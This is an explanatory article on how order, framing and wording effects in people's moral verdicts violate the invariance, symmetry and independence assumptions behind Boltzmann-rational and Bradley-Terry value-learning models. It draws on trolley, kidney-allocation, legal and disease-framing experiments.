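# Order, Framing and Wording Effects in Moral Judgment: Systematic Error and What It Does to Value Learning

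## How a learner reads moral verdicts, and what it assumes about error

Order, framing and wording effects occur when people judge the same moral case differently because of how it is presented. Someone who has just judged one dilemma may judge the next differently from someone who sees it first. A medical programme may seem acceptable when described by how many people it saves, but doubtful when described by how many die. Small changes in the question can also change people's answers, such as asking whether an act is "wrong" instead of whether it is "permissible". Psychologists have measured these effects for decades, and philosophers disagree about what they imply about the reliability of moral intuition.

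The shifts also matter for value learning, a branch of artificial intelligence. A value learner is a system that infers what people value, or what is right, from their choices or moral verdicts. A moral verdict is a person's answer on whether an act is right, wrong, permissible or better than another. Researchers use verdicts because nobody has a formal specification of ethics to program in. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, call this lack arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and propose aggregating people's opinions instead. Any such learner needs a rule that links people's answers to their values and allows for mistakes in those answers. More data corrects for the kind of mistake the rule allows for, but may not correct for other kinds.

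### The likelihood

The usual rule comes from models of choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to unify many kinds of human feedback, from comparisons to switching a robot off. A person's chance of picking an option rises exponentially with the option's value. For two options A and B, with values v(A) and v(B), the chance of picking A is

P(A) = exp(β·v(A)) / [exp(β·v(A)) + exp(β·v(B))]

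This is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, named after a physics formula of the same shape. The parameter β stands for how reliable the person is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain that the person answers at random when β = 0 and always picks the better option as β goes to infinity. They add that much earlier work leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

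Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β·v(A)) leaves only the difference between the two values. Write v for that difference, v(A) − v(B), and the rule shrinks to

P(verdict for A) = σ(βv), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With β = 1, a difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The log-odds of the verdict, defined as the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), equal βv, so plotting them against v gives a straight line.

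A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from answers. It starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis about what is valuable. After every answer, it updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each belief by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. Suppose a learner thinks an act is equally likely to be wrong or permissible, and that judges get such cases right 70% of the time. One verdict of "wrong" moves the odds that the act is wrong from even to 7 to 3 (0.7/0.3). Three such verdicts move them to (7/3)³, or nearly 13 to 1.

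### From choices to verdicts

In a model of choice, v is what the chooser gains, such as a shorter walk to work or a better meal. For moral verdicts, v has to be a difference in moral value, because someone who decides which of two strangers should receive an organ gains nothing from either answer. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that moral preferences concern harms to others and that people intend them to be impartial.

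v has two possible interpretations. It may be a moral fact, meaning that one act really is better than the other by some amount, and the verdict is a noisy reading of that fact, as an imprecise thermometer gives a noisy reading of the temperature. Or it may be the judge's own settled view, the answer he or she would keep returning to, and the verdict is a noisy reading of that view. Neither interpretation assumes utilitarianism. Keswani and colleagues note that the same mathematics fits a judge who cares about a patient's past misbehaviour, which a utilitarian would ignore.

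The two readings have different implications when people disagree. If v is a fact, two judges who keep contradicting each other cannot both be right, and pooling their verdicts looks like a way to cancel mistakes. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, hope that a system combining many people's views might be morally better than any one of them, because individual mistakes "are washed out in the aggregate". If v is a settled view, each judge has their own v, and two judges can disagree without either being wrong.

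Conitzer and colleagues also observe in the same paper that the language and order of dilemmas can produce consistently different responses, and that how a designer should handle this depends on the goal. A system has to reproduce the shifts if it is meant to predict human verdicts, but it may have to avoid them if it is meant to judge coherently. The shifts count as contamination only for the second goal, and it is disputed whether they are errors at all.

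### A real case: who should receive the kidney

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) applied the idea by building survey responses into an algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors, and software finds the swaps. Often several solutions save the same number of people, and the researchers wanted public moral judgment to break the tie.

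They first asked 100 people which patient attributes an allocation policy should consider, and kept the three most popular categories. From these they built eight fictional patients, each either 30 or 70 years old, a rare or a heavy drinker before diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people then each judged all 28 possible pairs, for 8,092 comparisons in total. The task mixed choice and verdict a little, because participants imagined that they were responsible for allocating the kidney but were asked which patient they believed *should* receive it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues later ran their own kidney surveys, which also asked about "should" rather than "would", and they give this wording as one reason to count the answers as moral (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024).

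Freedman and colleagues turned the comparisons into weights with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. Each patient profile i has a positive score p(i), and the chance that a respondent prefers i to j is p(i)/(p(i) + p(j)). This is the Boltzmann formula with p(i) = exp(β·v(i)). The young, healthy, rarely drinking patient won 94.0% of its comparisons and got a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the same patient with heavy drinking instead of cancer scored 0.103. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003. The first two scores give a 1/1.236, or 81%, chance that a respondent prefers the healthy patient to the one with cancer in remission.

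The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise object to treating the scores as amounts of social benefit. The ratio of two scores is exp(βv), so a larger ratio can reflect a larger moral difference or just more reliable judges. In practice, the ranking mattered more than the sizes of the scores. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order, their simulated exchange matched almost the same patients. Using any such weights still had a large effect, since the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and do not recommend the weights for a real exchange.

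The researchers showed each participant the pairs in random order, and for half of the participants they swapped which patient stood higher on the screen. This is counterbalancing, which means showing each order or frame equally often. But the fitted model doesn't include the order of the pairs or the position on the screen. In that respect it is a naive learner, a value learner that uses the Boltzmann-rational likelihood and ignores how the case was presented.

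In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) criticised the earlier method for omitting differences between people. It represents everybody with a single set of scores, yet some respondents preferred the heavy drinker to the rare drinker. Her replacement estimates a distribution of weights across people and draws from it as patients enter the exchange. A split among judges is therefore weak evidence of error by itself, since it may come from noise or from real differences in their views.

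Other projects use closely related rules. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Their model assumes normally distributed error instead of logistic error, which makes little difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model the foundational preference model for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training language models on people's comparisons of their answers.

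### Three assumptions about error

The expression σ(βv) contains only a value and a reliability, so anyone who fits it to verdicts makes three assumptions. Experiments can test all three.

The first assumption, invariance, is that the same case gets the same answer probabilities however it is presented. The formula has no term for the case that came before, for the description in terms of lives or deaths, or for the verb in the question. Keswani and colleagues list insensitivity to the sequence of questions among the common assumptions of preference learning, and warn that research in moral psychology gives reason to doubt it for moral judgments. A simple test, in principle, is to give one case to two random groups in two presentations and compare the answers.

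Symmetry is the assumption that errors are equally likely in either direction. It is easier to see in an equivalent version of the model, in which the judge senses v, a random disturbance raises or lowers it, and the judge answers according to the sign of the result. When the disturbance follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, the answer probabilities are exactly σ(βv). Because the centre is zero, a judge who mistakes a right act for a wrong one 30% of the time will also mistake an equally wrong act for a right one 30% of the time. For any β above zero, the judge is right more often than wrong, and lowering β moves the answers towards 50% but never past it. So β can represent the amount of error but not a bias towards one verdict.

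Ghosal and colleagues used simulations to test how well a well-chosen β can compensate for a systematic bias. They generated feedback from simulated people with known biases in small navigation puzzles, then fitted β to it. Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were over-optimistic about what would happen. Navigation is very different from moral judgment, but the limitation comes from the formula.

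The last assumption is independence, which means that an error on one verdict makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The learner in the earlier example relied on it when it multiplied together three factors of 7/3, one for each judge. If the same preceding case had influenced all three judges so that they were always right or wrong together, their three verdicts would have provided only as much evidence as one, and the odds should have stayed at 7 to 3. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) says that Boltzmann models of behaviour fail when people's deviations are "not independent, but instead consistent over time". Its example is a commuter who has three routes to work and has taken the same one four days running, although another is shorter. If the learner already knows that she wants to reach the office quickly, those four days don't change the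 Boltzmann model's prediction that she will take the shortest route on the fifth.

Error that is symmetric and independent is random, and it averages out. Systematic error pushes many verdicts the same way, so averaging does not remove it. One person's habits, like the commuter's, fall in between. Asking a consistently harsh judge many times does not remove the harshness. Averaging over a large group may remove it, because lenient judges can offset harsh ones, but it does not remove a bias that every judge shares.

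Presentation effects are the obvious candidates for errors that push many people's verdicts in the same direction. An order effect is a change in the verdict on a case caused by which cases the judge considered before it. A framing effect is a change caused by describing the same outcomes as gains (lives saved) or as losses (deaths). A wording effect is a change caused by other small differences in the wording of the case or question. All of them break invariance by definition, and what else they break depends on the survey. An order effect threatens independence most directly, because one case influences the verdict on another and people who saw the same sequence are pushed the same way. A framing effect breaks symmetry when everyone reads the same frame, since the errors then fall mostly on one side, and a wording that makes "yes" the easier answer does the same. If each respondent gets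 a separately randomised order, an order effect may appear in the learner's data only as extra noise.

Judges who never meet can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats the assumption that they must err independently as a standard mistake. Even secret votes can have common causes that correlate their errors, such as shared evidence, shared concepts, or heat and noise in the room. The text of a survey question is a common cause for everyone who reads it. Once the frame is known, the remaining errors may well be independent again, but under a misleading frame each judge may also be wrong more often than right. If a survey uses only one frame, its data can't reveal this problem, because the answers fit σ(βv) well with the wrong v.

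A push of a given size and direction changes close verdicts more than lopsided ones. Adding 0.2 to the log-odds moves a verdict from 50% to 55%, but only from 95% to about 96%. Random error also shows most in close cases. Boerstler and colleagues found that people asked repeatedly about the same patients changed their answers roughly 10 to 18% of the time on controversial pairs, and hardly ever on easy ones. Purely random error would produce that pattern too, so instability alone is not evidence of a systematic push.

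### What a shared push does to a majority

The case for pooling verdicts goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1785 he proved that if judges err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If 101 judges are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is wrong in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 cases.

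Now suppose all 101 judges read the case in a presentation that pushes them towards the wrong answer, by about 1.25 on the log-odds scale, so that each is right with probability 0.4. The judges still do not talk to each other, and their errors are still independent given the presentation. The majority is right about 2% of the time. Adding more judges makes this worse, and with 1,001 under the same push, the majority is right less than once in a billion trials.

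The majority's accuracy collapses only if the push takes each judge's chance of being right below one half. If that chance falls only from 0.7 to 0.6, the majority of 101 judges is still right about 98% of the time. This drop would barely affect someone who only wanted to know which of two options is better, but a learner that also estimates how large v is would still go wrong. In a closer case, the same ten-point drop, from 0.55 to 0.45, lowers the majority's accuracy from about 84% to about 16%.

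## Experiments that change the order of cases

Experiments can test whether real judges share a push of this kind. Most experiments on order use the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, also called Footbridge, there is no side track, and the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Each act kills one person and saves five, but most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

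To test for an order effect, researchers randomly assign people to judge Switch and then Push, or Push and then Switch. Comparing verdicts on Switch with verdicts on Push is a within-subjects comparison, because every participant judges both cases. The test for an order effect is a between-subjects comparison, because it compares verdicts on Switch from the group that judged it first with verdicts from the group that judged it after Push. The first group's verdicts are the baseline, because no earlier case could have influenced them. The same data can be used to test for an order effect on Push, and the two tests often give different results.

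### The trolley experiments

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, presented three series of dilemmas, each in forward and reversed order. They concluded that order affected answers in the series that used a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in the other two. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed these data one dilemma at a time. In the series of only trolley cases, agreement with acting in Switch was significantly lower when Switch came last (a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time). Agreement with pushing the man did not change significantly. Another series combined Switch with two medical cases in which the death of one healthy person would save five patients. On a scale from −5 to +5, Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it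 came after the medical cases, while ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In the last series, of five dissimilar dilemmas, ratings shifted for only one. Each comparison included only 59 or 70 people, and Wiegmann and colleagues chose the comparisons after the results were in, which makes chance findings more likely.

The same asymmetry appears in a small study of 62 Italian law students by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*. Diverting the trolley was morally acceptable to 94% of the 35 students who saw Switch first and 78% of the 27 who saw Push first. Acceptance of pushing the man was 48% when Push came first and 46% when it came second. The drop for Switch is weak evidence by itself, since Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, shows that a difference at least this large would occur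 by chance about 7% of the time if order had no effect. There was a larger difference in the share who said that diverting the trolley amounts to intentionally killing the person on the side track, which was 29% when Switch came first and 59% when it came after Push.

Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, surveyed 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, of whom 112 judged both cases. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the permissibility of diverting the trolley at 4.59 on average when Switch came first and 3.80 when it came after Push. The difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation, gives a Cohen's d of about 0.6, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large.

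Wiegmann and colleagues inferred from the earlier results that order lowers the ratings only of acts that people approve of when they judge them alone, and only right after a case that they disapprove of. To test this, they wrote five trolley cases, each weighing three lives against one, and had 100 students rate one case each. The average ratings ranged from 1.95 for Push to 4.45 for Switch on a scale from 1 to 6. Another 50 people then judged all five cases, half of them moving in small steps from Push to Switch and the other half in the reverse order.

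Switch had an average rating of 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, a d of about 0.95. Roughly seven in ten people approved of diverting the trolley when Switch came first, and roughly three in ten when it came last. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only three changed to approval at any point on the way to Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of the diversion, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push. Ratings of an intermediate case with a trapdoor also fell after Push, which did not fit the rule because people rated that case slightly negatively when they judged it alone. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore loosened the rule, so that a case need only be less objectionable than the one before it for its rating to fall.

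Later experiments have reproduced the asymmetry. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, asked 162 people whether the agent should act in each case. Approval of acting in Switch was lower when Push came first (d = 0.60), but approval of pushing did not change significantly with order. A later experiment in the same paper found the same pattern, with a drop of d = 0.69 for Switch.

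This asymmetry limits what counterbalancing can do. A symmetric effect would cancel when a researcher compares the two cases, but a one-sided effect leaves a bias in the average. In the five-case experiment, the two averages for Switch have a midpoint of 3.38, just on the disapproving side of the scale, while people who judged Switch alone gave it 4.45. A learner that pooled the counterbalanced answers would model people as slightly against diverting the trolley.

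### Two patients and a lifeboat

Trolley cases are artificial and closely resemble one another, so it matters whether the pattern holds for other kinds of cases. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, wrote pairs of life-or-death legal cases and ran five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople. They call a case labile if verdicts on it change with its position and stable if they do not. A change is called assimilation if verdicts move towards those on the preceding case, as verdicts on Switch do after Push, and contrast if they move away.

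In Study 1, 199 people aged 40 to 65 imagined being the judge in a civil case. A hospital patient wants to kill himself on the premises so that his organs can save two other patients, and he and the hospital ask the court whether this is lawful. In one version the patient has multiple sclerosis (MS), and in the other he has long-term depression. Participants rated the acceptability of the MS application at 57.9 out of 100 when it came first and 43.4 when it came after the depression case (d = 0.43). The share who would grant it fell from 62% to 39%, again reversing the majority. Ratings of the depression application went from 32.8 to 27.2, which was not a significant change. This looks like the trolley pattern, with ratings of the labile case (MS) moving toward those of the case before it (assimilation).

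The next pair of cases came from criminal law, where laypeople decide guilt, and was based on an English case of 1884 in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In both versions, three men are starving in a lifeboat. In the "captain" version they draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the other two kill him. In the "apprentice" version the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and stab him after he falls asleep. Participants acted as jurors, gave a verdict, and rated out of 100 how reasonable it was for the killers to plead that circumstances had forced them. Troop and Lagnado recruited 210 people for this study, and the verdict counts cover 202 of them.

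The apprentice case, the less acceptable of the two, was rated 51.5 when it came first and 36.2 when it came second (d = 0.51), so its rating moved away from that of the captain case before it. The captain case was stable, with ratings of 69.3 when it came first and 64.4 when it came second. The trolley pattern would instead have predicted a lower rating for the captain case after the apprentice case, and no change for the apprentice case. Guilty verdicts on the apprentice's killers rose from 71% to 82%, a change that just missed significance.

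Study 3, which had 300 new participants in three groups, repeated this comparison. Of those who judged only the apprentice case, 71% returned a guilty verdict, compared with 92% of those who judged the captain case first. The latter group's ratings of reasonableness were also 0.74 points lower on a seven-point scale. The contrast effect is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but it was small compared with the differences between people. A participant's group accounted for only about 4% of the variance in the ratings.

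The table gives the verdicts from all three studies. Its last column converts each change to log-odds.

| Case | Harsh verdicts when the case came first | Harsh verdicts when it came second | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS patient (Study 1) | 37 of 98 refused | 62 of 101 refused | +0.96 |
| Depressed patient (Study 1) | 80 of 101 refused | 89 of 98 refused | +0.95 |
| Captain (Study 2) | 37 of 99 guilty | 49 of 103 guilty | +0.42 |
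| Apprentice (Study 2) | 73 of 103 guilty | 81 of 99 guilty | +0.61 |
| Apprentice (Study 3) | 72 of 102 guilty | 90 of 98 guilty | +1.54 |

On this scale, the "stable" depression case shifted as much as the "labile" MS case. The change looks smaller in percentages because verdicts on the depressed patient were lopsided in both orders. The estimate for the depression case is imprecise, but the change is significant. It is a contrast effect, since refusals rose after the more acceptable case. In Study 2, the difference between the captain and apprentice verdicts is also small, and neither change is significant alone. How stable a case seems therefore depends partly on the scale. The direction of the change is more consistent, since verdicts in every row were harsher when the case came second.

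### What might cause the shifts

On a salience explanation, one case draws attention to a consideration that people would otherwise overlook in the other. The effect can be asymmetric because the revealing detail may appear in only one of the cases, and it can shift judgments either way because the detail can count for or against an act. The patients and lifeboat cases both fit this explanation, but an explanation this flexible is hard to refute unless someone names the consideration beforehand.

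Troop and Lagnado did name one for the lifeboat. The captain case may remind people that the sailors could have drawn lots, which makes the secret killing of the apprentice look worse. (A change of that sort might be a lesson and not an error.) They tested the idea by supplying the reminder without the captain case:

- In the third group of Study 3, a prosecutor pointed out that the sailors could have drawn lots. The guilty rate was 75%, against 71% without the reminder.
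- In Study 4, 114 students judged the apprentice case, 29 of them alone and 85 after discussing it in groups of four to six, where somebody might think of a lottery. The guilty rate was 72% in both conditions.
- In Study 5, with 200 people, half read a prosecution speech about the whaling ship *Essex*, whose shipwrecked crew had drawn lots to decide whom to kill. The guilty rate was 68%, against 63% for people who read a neutral speech.

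None of these differences is significant. When asked afterwards what the sailors could have done, 37% of the people who had read about the *Essex* mentioned a fairer way of choosing the victim, compared with 9% of the others. Yet ratings of reasonableness were almost identical, at 3.03 and 3.09 out of 7. This is evidence against the salience explanation, but it is not decisive, because most readers of the speech still did not mention a lottery.

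Study 4 is also relevant to the assumption that judges err independently, because after the discussions, 74 of the 85 group members privately gave the same verdict as their group.

Other findings count against the salience explanation in the trolley cases. Lombrozo's participants read both Switch and Push before rating either one, so those who rated Switch first already knew about the man on the bridge, yet the order effect still appeared. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, asked people which facts count as moral reasons, whatever they thought of the act overall. If Push makes the bystander's death more salient, more people should count that death as a reason against acting in Switch. In an experiment with 300 people, the share who did so fell from 90% when Switch came first to 78% when it came after a version of Push. Agreement that saving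 five lives is a reason in favour also fell, from 93% to 75%. Of Andow's two earlier experiments, one found a weaker effect and the other found no significant effect. Many people also disagreed with statements that seem obviously true, so some of them may have been answering a different question.

The most common explanation is that people want to be consistent. After rejecting one act that kills one person to save several, they may not want to be seen approving of another. This predicts assimilation in both cases, with approval of Switch falling after Push and approval of Push rising after Switch. To explain why approval of Push doesn't rise, defenders add that some cases are so clear that people's judgments of them can't change much. Wiegmann and colleagues explain the asymmetry differently. They suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission, so someone who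 rejects the push may form a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply it to the next case, while someone who approves of the diversion forms no principle to apply.

Lombrozo's data give the consistency account some support. She also asked about acts such as lying and torture, to see whether people judged them by consequences or by fixed rules. When people saw Switch and Push together, their ratings of the two cases moved closer only among those who leaned towards consequences, the people with a reason to treat the cases alike. The lifeboat is the main evidence against the account, because the verdicts there moved apart. Those jurors also didn't profess much attachment to consistency. In Study 2, 88% said that each case should be decided on its own merits, and 61% said that the earlier case had not influenced them.

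According to the emotional account, Push arouses an aversion that lingers and makes the next case seem worse, whereas Switch arouses little emotion that could carry over. Lanteri and colleagues favour a version in which the reaction to pushing a man is too strong for calmer reasoning to change. The account predicts that people will judge Switch more harshly after Push but judge Push much the same after Switch, which is what the trolley experiments found. It could also explain the lifeboat results, since both stories are gruesome and participants judged each somewhat more harshly when it came second. The speech about the *Essex* also described cannibalism and had almost no effect, but participants read it after the apprentice case and did not have to judge it.

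Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed a different theory in 2014, which Mihailov and colleagues describe and test. It explains the order effect by the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, the act leads to the rescue of the five by one path and to the bystander's death by another, and people normally attend to the rescue. In Push, a single path leads from the push to the man's death and from his death to the rescue, and people attend to the link between push and death. When Push comes first, people carry this focus over to Switch, which also has a path from act to death, so their judgment of Switch changes. When Switch comes first, they can't carry over their focus on a direct path to the rescue, because in Push the rescue happens through the man's death, so their judgment of Push stays the same.

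Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a case in which the agent saves five people by pushing *them* off the track, and the trolley continues and kills someone else. The theory predicts no order effect between this case and Push, because neither focus can transfer, and they found none. If Push had left a lingering aversion, the ratings should have been lower after it.

Mihailov and colleagues then looked for order effects where emotions are weaker, first by replacing the push with a remote-controlled trapdoor. The gap between the two cases was larger when Switch came first than when the trapdoor came first, but neither case alone shifted significantly. They count this against the emotional account, but the evidence is weak because a milder case should produce a smaller carry-over on that account too.

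Their experiments with teacups are more informative, and use cases with the same causal structures as Switch and Push. In the counterpart to Switch, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and the agent can divert it towards one cup. In the counterpart to Push, the agent throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it. When 333 people judged whether the agent had broken a household rule against breaking cups, order made no significant difference. When 311 people judged whether the agent should act, they found diverting the train less acceptable if they had seen the throw first (d = 0.45), and throwing the cup more acceptable if they had seen the diversion first (d = 0.27).

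The shift in both directions is hard to reconcile with an aversion to harming people, and it contradicts the causal theory, under which judgments of only one case can shift. A simple wish for consistency would produce shifts in both directions. Mihailov and colleagues call the result a puzzle and suggest that causal structure may matter less when nobody's life is at stake. The legal cases are also a problem for the causal theory, because both patients die by the same causal route, as do both sailors, so causal structure gives no reason for judgments of one case in a pair to shift more than judgments of the other.

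### Predicting the direction

None of the four explanations covers all the results, which limits how well anyone can predict the effect of order on a new pair of cases. Wiegmann and colleagues' rule worked well for the trolley cases, where they stated it in advance and later replications supported it. It also identifies the right case in the pair about patients, but it identifies the wrong one for the lifeboat and fails both times with the teacups. Troop and Lagnado expected order to affect one case in each of their pairs more than the other, but had no theoretical reason to say which.

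A looser rule fits better. In the experiments described here in which people judged whether to sacrifice a human life, coming second either made the verdict on an act harsher or left it about the same. The one case that became significantly more acceptable in second place, the thrown teacup, had no human victim. If the rule holds generally, the error is systematic, and verdicts pooled over many such cases would lean towards condemnation. But the rule was fitted to results already known, and nearly all of the pairs combined an act that most people accept with one that most people reject. Position alone cannot be the cause either, because close to half of the Italian students accepted pushing the man when that case came first, and the share barely fell when it came second, although it had plenty of room to fall.

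The size of the shift is harder to predict than its direction. Mihailov and colleagues expect larger effects when people rate the two cases very differently in isolation. Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that similarity strengthens the effect. They attribute the unusually large drop in Switch to the small steps between their five cases, but they did not vary similarity to test this. These experiments also gave each person only two to five cases, whereas each participant in the kidney survey judged 28 pairs. Over that many judgments, the influence of earlier cases might build up, or it might fade as people settle into a policy.

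## Experiments that change the description or the question

Order experiments keep the wording of a case fixed and change what people judge before it. Psychologists have also changed the description of the case or the question asked about it. The resulting shifts are harder to average out in practice, because researchers can shuffle the cases in a survey for each respondent but usually give everyone the same description and question.

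### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known framing experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to combat it.

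One group of 152 people read about lives saved. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 people read about deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Program D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. A and C describe the same outcome, because saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, and B and D describe the same gamble. Yet 72% of those who read about lives saved preferred the certain option, compared with only 22% of those who read about deaths.

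That is a drop of 2.2 on the log-odds scale, whereas the largest shift in Troop and Lagnado's legal cases was 1.54. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is prospect theory, a model of how people evaluate risky options. It assumes that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit matters less than the one before. The step from 0 to 100 lives saved feels larger than the step from 500 to 600, and the same goes for deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that felt value is the square root of the number of lives saved, or minus the square root of the number of deaths. People then prefer saving 200 for certain, which has a value of √200, or 14.1, to a one-in-three chance of saving 600, which has a value of a third of √600, or 8.2. With deaths, they prefer the gamble, because a two-in-three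 chance of losing 600 has a value of −16.3, while the certain loss of 400 has a value of −√400, or −20. Any value curve that flattens like this produces the same two rankings. The theory also assumes that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences.

So prospect theory predicts the direction of a framing effect, whereas the accounts of order effects could seldom predict a direction for a new pair of cases. Describing outcomes as gains should push a group towards the certain option, and describing them as losses should push it towards the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman call their effects "large and systematic, although by no means universal", and the prediction is only for groups, since they note that the theory describes some individuals poorly.

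A learner that saw only the "saved" version would infer that people are cautious with other people's lives, and one that saw only the "die" version would infer that people prefer to gamble with them. Counterbalancing the two versions gives 47% for the certain option, which looks like indifference, but the data can't show whether 47% is right. In an order experiment, the people who judge a case first provide a baseline. This experiment has no version without a frame, so it measures the difference between the two frames but not how far each one moves people from their settled view. The midpoint is correct only if the frames move people equally far in opposite directions.

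Tversky and Kahneman found a related effect when they changed how they presented the probabilities. Most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75, but they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In another version, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, and the probability of that was 10%. If it did, the choice was between a certain loss of 75 lives and an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall probabilities were again 10% and 8%, but people answered as if the loss of 75 lives were certain.

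The disease problem has held up well in replications. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, reran thirteen psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, eleven of them from outside the United States. Ten replicated consistently, including the disease problem, although its effect was distinctly smaller than in 1981. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an online record of attempts to replicate the 1981 paper, lists four, all successful. One of them, from 2021, found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the effect depends on people reading numbers such as "200" loosely, but Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly* on the blog Data Colada, reported that it also appeared with precise wording.

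### How far the effect extends

It is less clear how much framing affects moral verdicts in general. The main evidence is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) searched 3,613 articles and kept 109, which covered 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. They included only experiments that described the same moral case both positively and negatively, with the same expected outcome in both descriptions. They counted medical decisions made for someone else as moral judgments, but excluded decisions about one's own treatment.

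The pooled effect for between-subjects designs was d = 0.50. If support for an option averages 50% across two frames, an effect of that size means about 61% favour it in one frame and 39% in the other. McDonald and colleagues found similar effects for students and non-students and almost identical effects online and in person.

The effect varies a lot around this average. McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the variance among the between-subjects results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, about 6% of them run in the opposite direction from the one Tversky and Kahneman found. The bias would still be highly predictable, provided that 0.50 is the right average.

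The estimated effect is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. A funnel plot can help detect this bias by showing each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with large studies clustered near the true effect and small ones scattered widely on both sides. In this literature, small studies with small effects were largely missing. Many studies also had results that only just reached statistical significance, a pattern that McDonald and colleagues say would be very unlikely by chance. They suspect that journals filtered out other results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance.

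To correct the average, they used a procedure called trim-and-fill. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate how many small studies with large effects have no counterpart on the other side of the funnel.
2. Remove those studies and recalculate the centre, repeating until the remaining funnel is symmetrical.
3. Put the removed studies back, and add an invented mirror image of each one on the empty side.
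4. Calculate the average again, including the invented studies.

The procedure added 93 studies and reduced the pooled effect to d = 0.22. In the example of two groups that split evenly on average, the gap shrinks from 61% versus 39% to 55% versus 45%.

Nobody observed those 93 studies. If the centre is 0.22, a small study with an effect of 0.90 gets a mirror image at −0.46, so the correction assumes that some researchers found reversed framing effects and didn't publish them. That may be true, but a funnel can also be lopsided because small studies really do have larger effects. They might use the original disease problem more often, for example, or test students in a quiet classroom. Trim-and-fill also adjusts only for missing studies, so it can't fix results that researchers pushed over the threshold of significance. Since it may correct too much or too little, 0.22 is good evidence that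 the published average is inflated, but a poor estimate of the true average.

The correction matters for the direction of the effect as well as its size. If the average is 0.22 and the spread stays at 0.32, about a quarter of the true effects would go in the opposite direction. This is a rough calculation, since adding 93 studies would also change the spread. But it suggests that the direction of a framing effect could be reliable on average and still hard to predict in a particular case.

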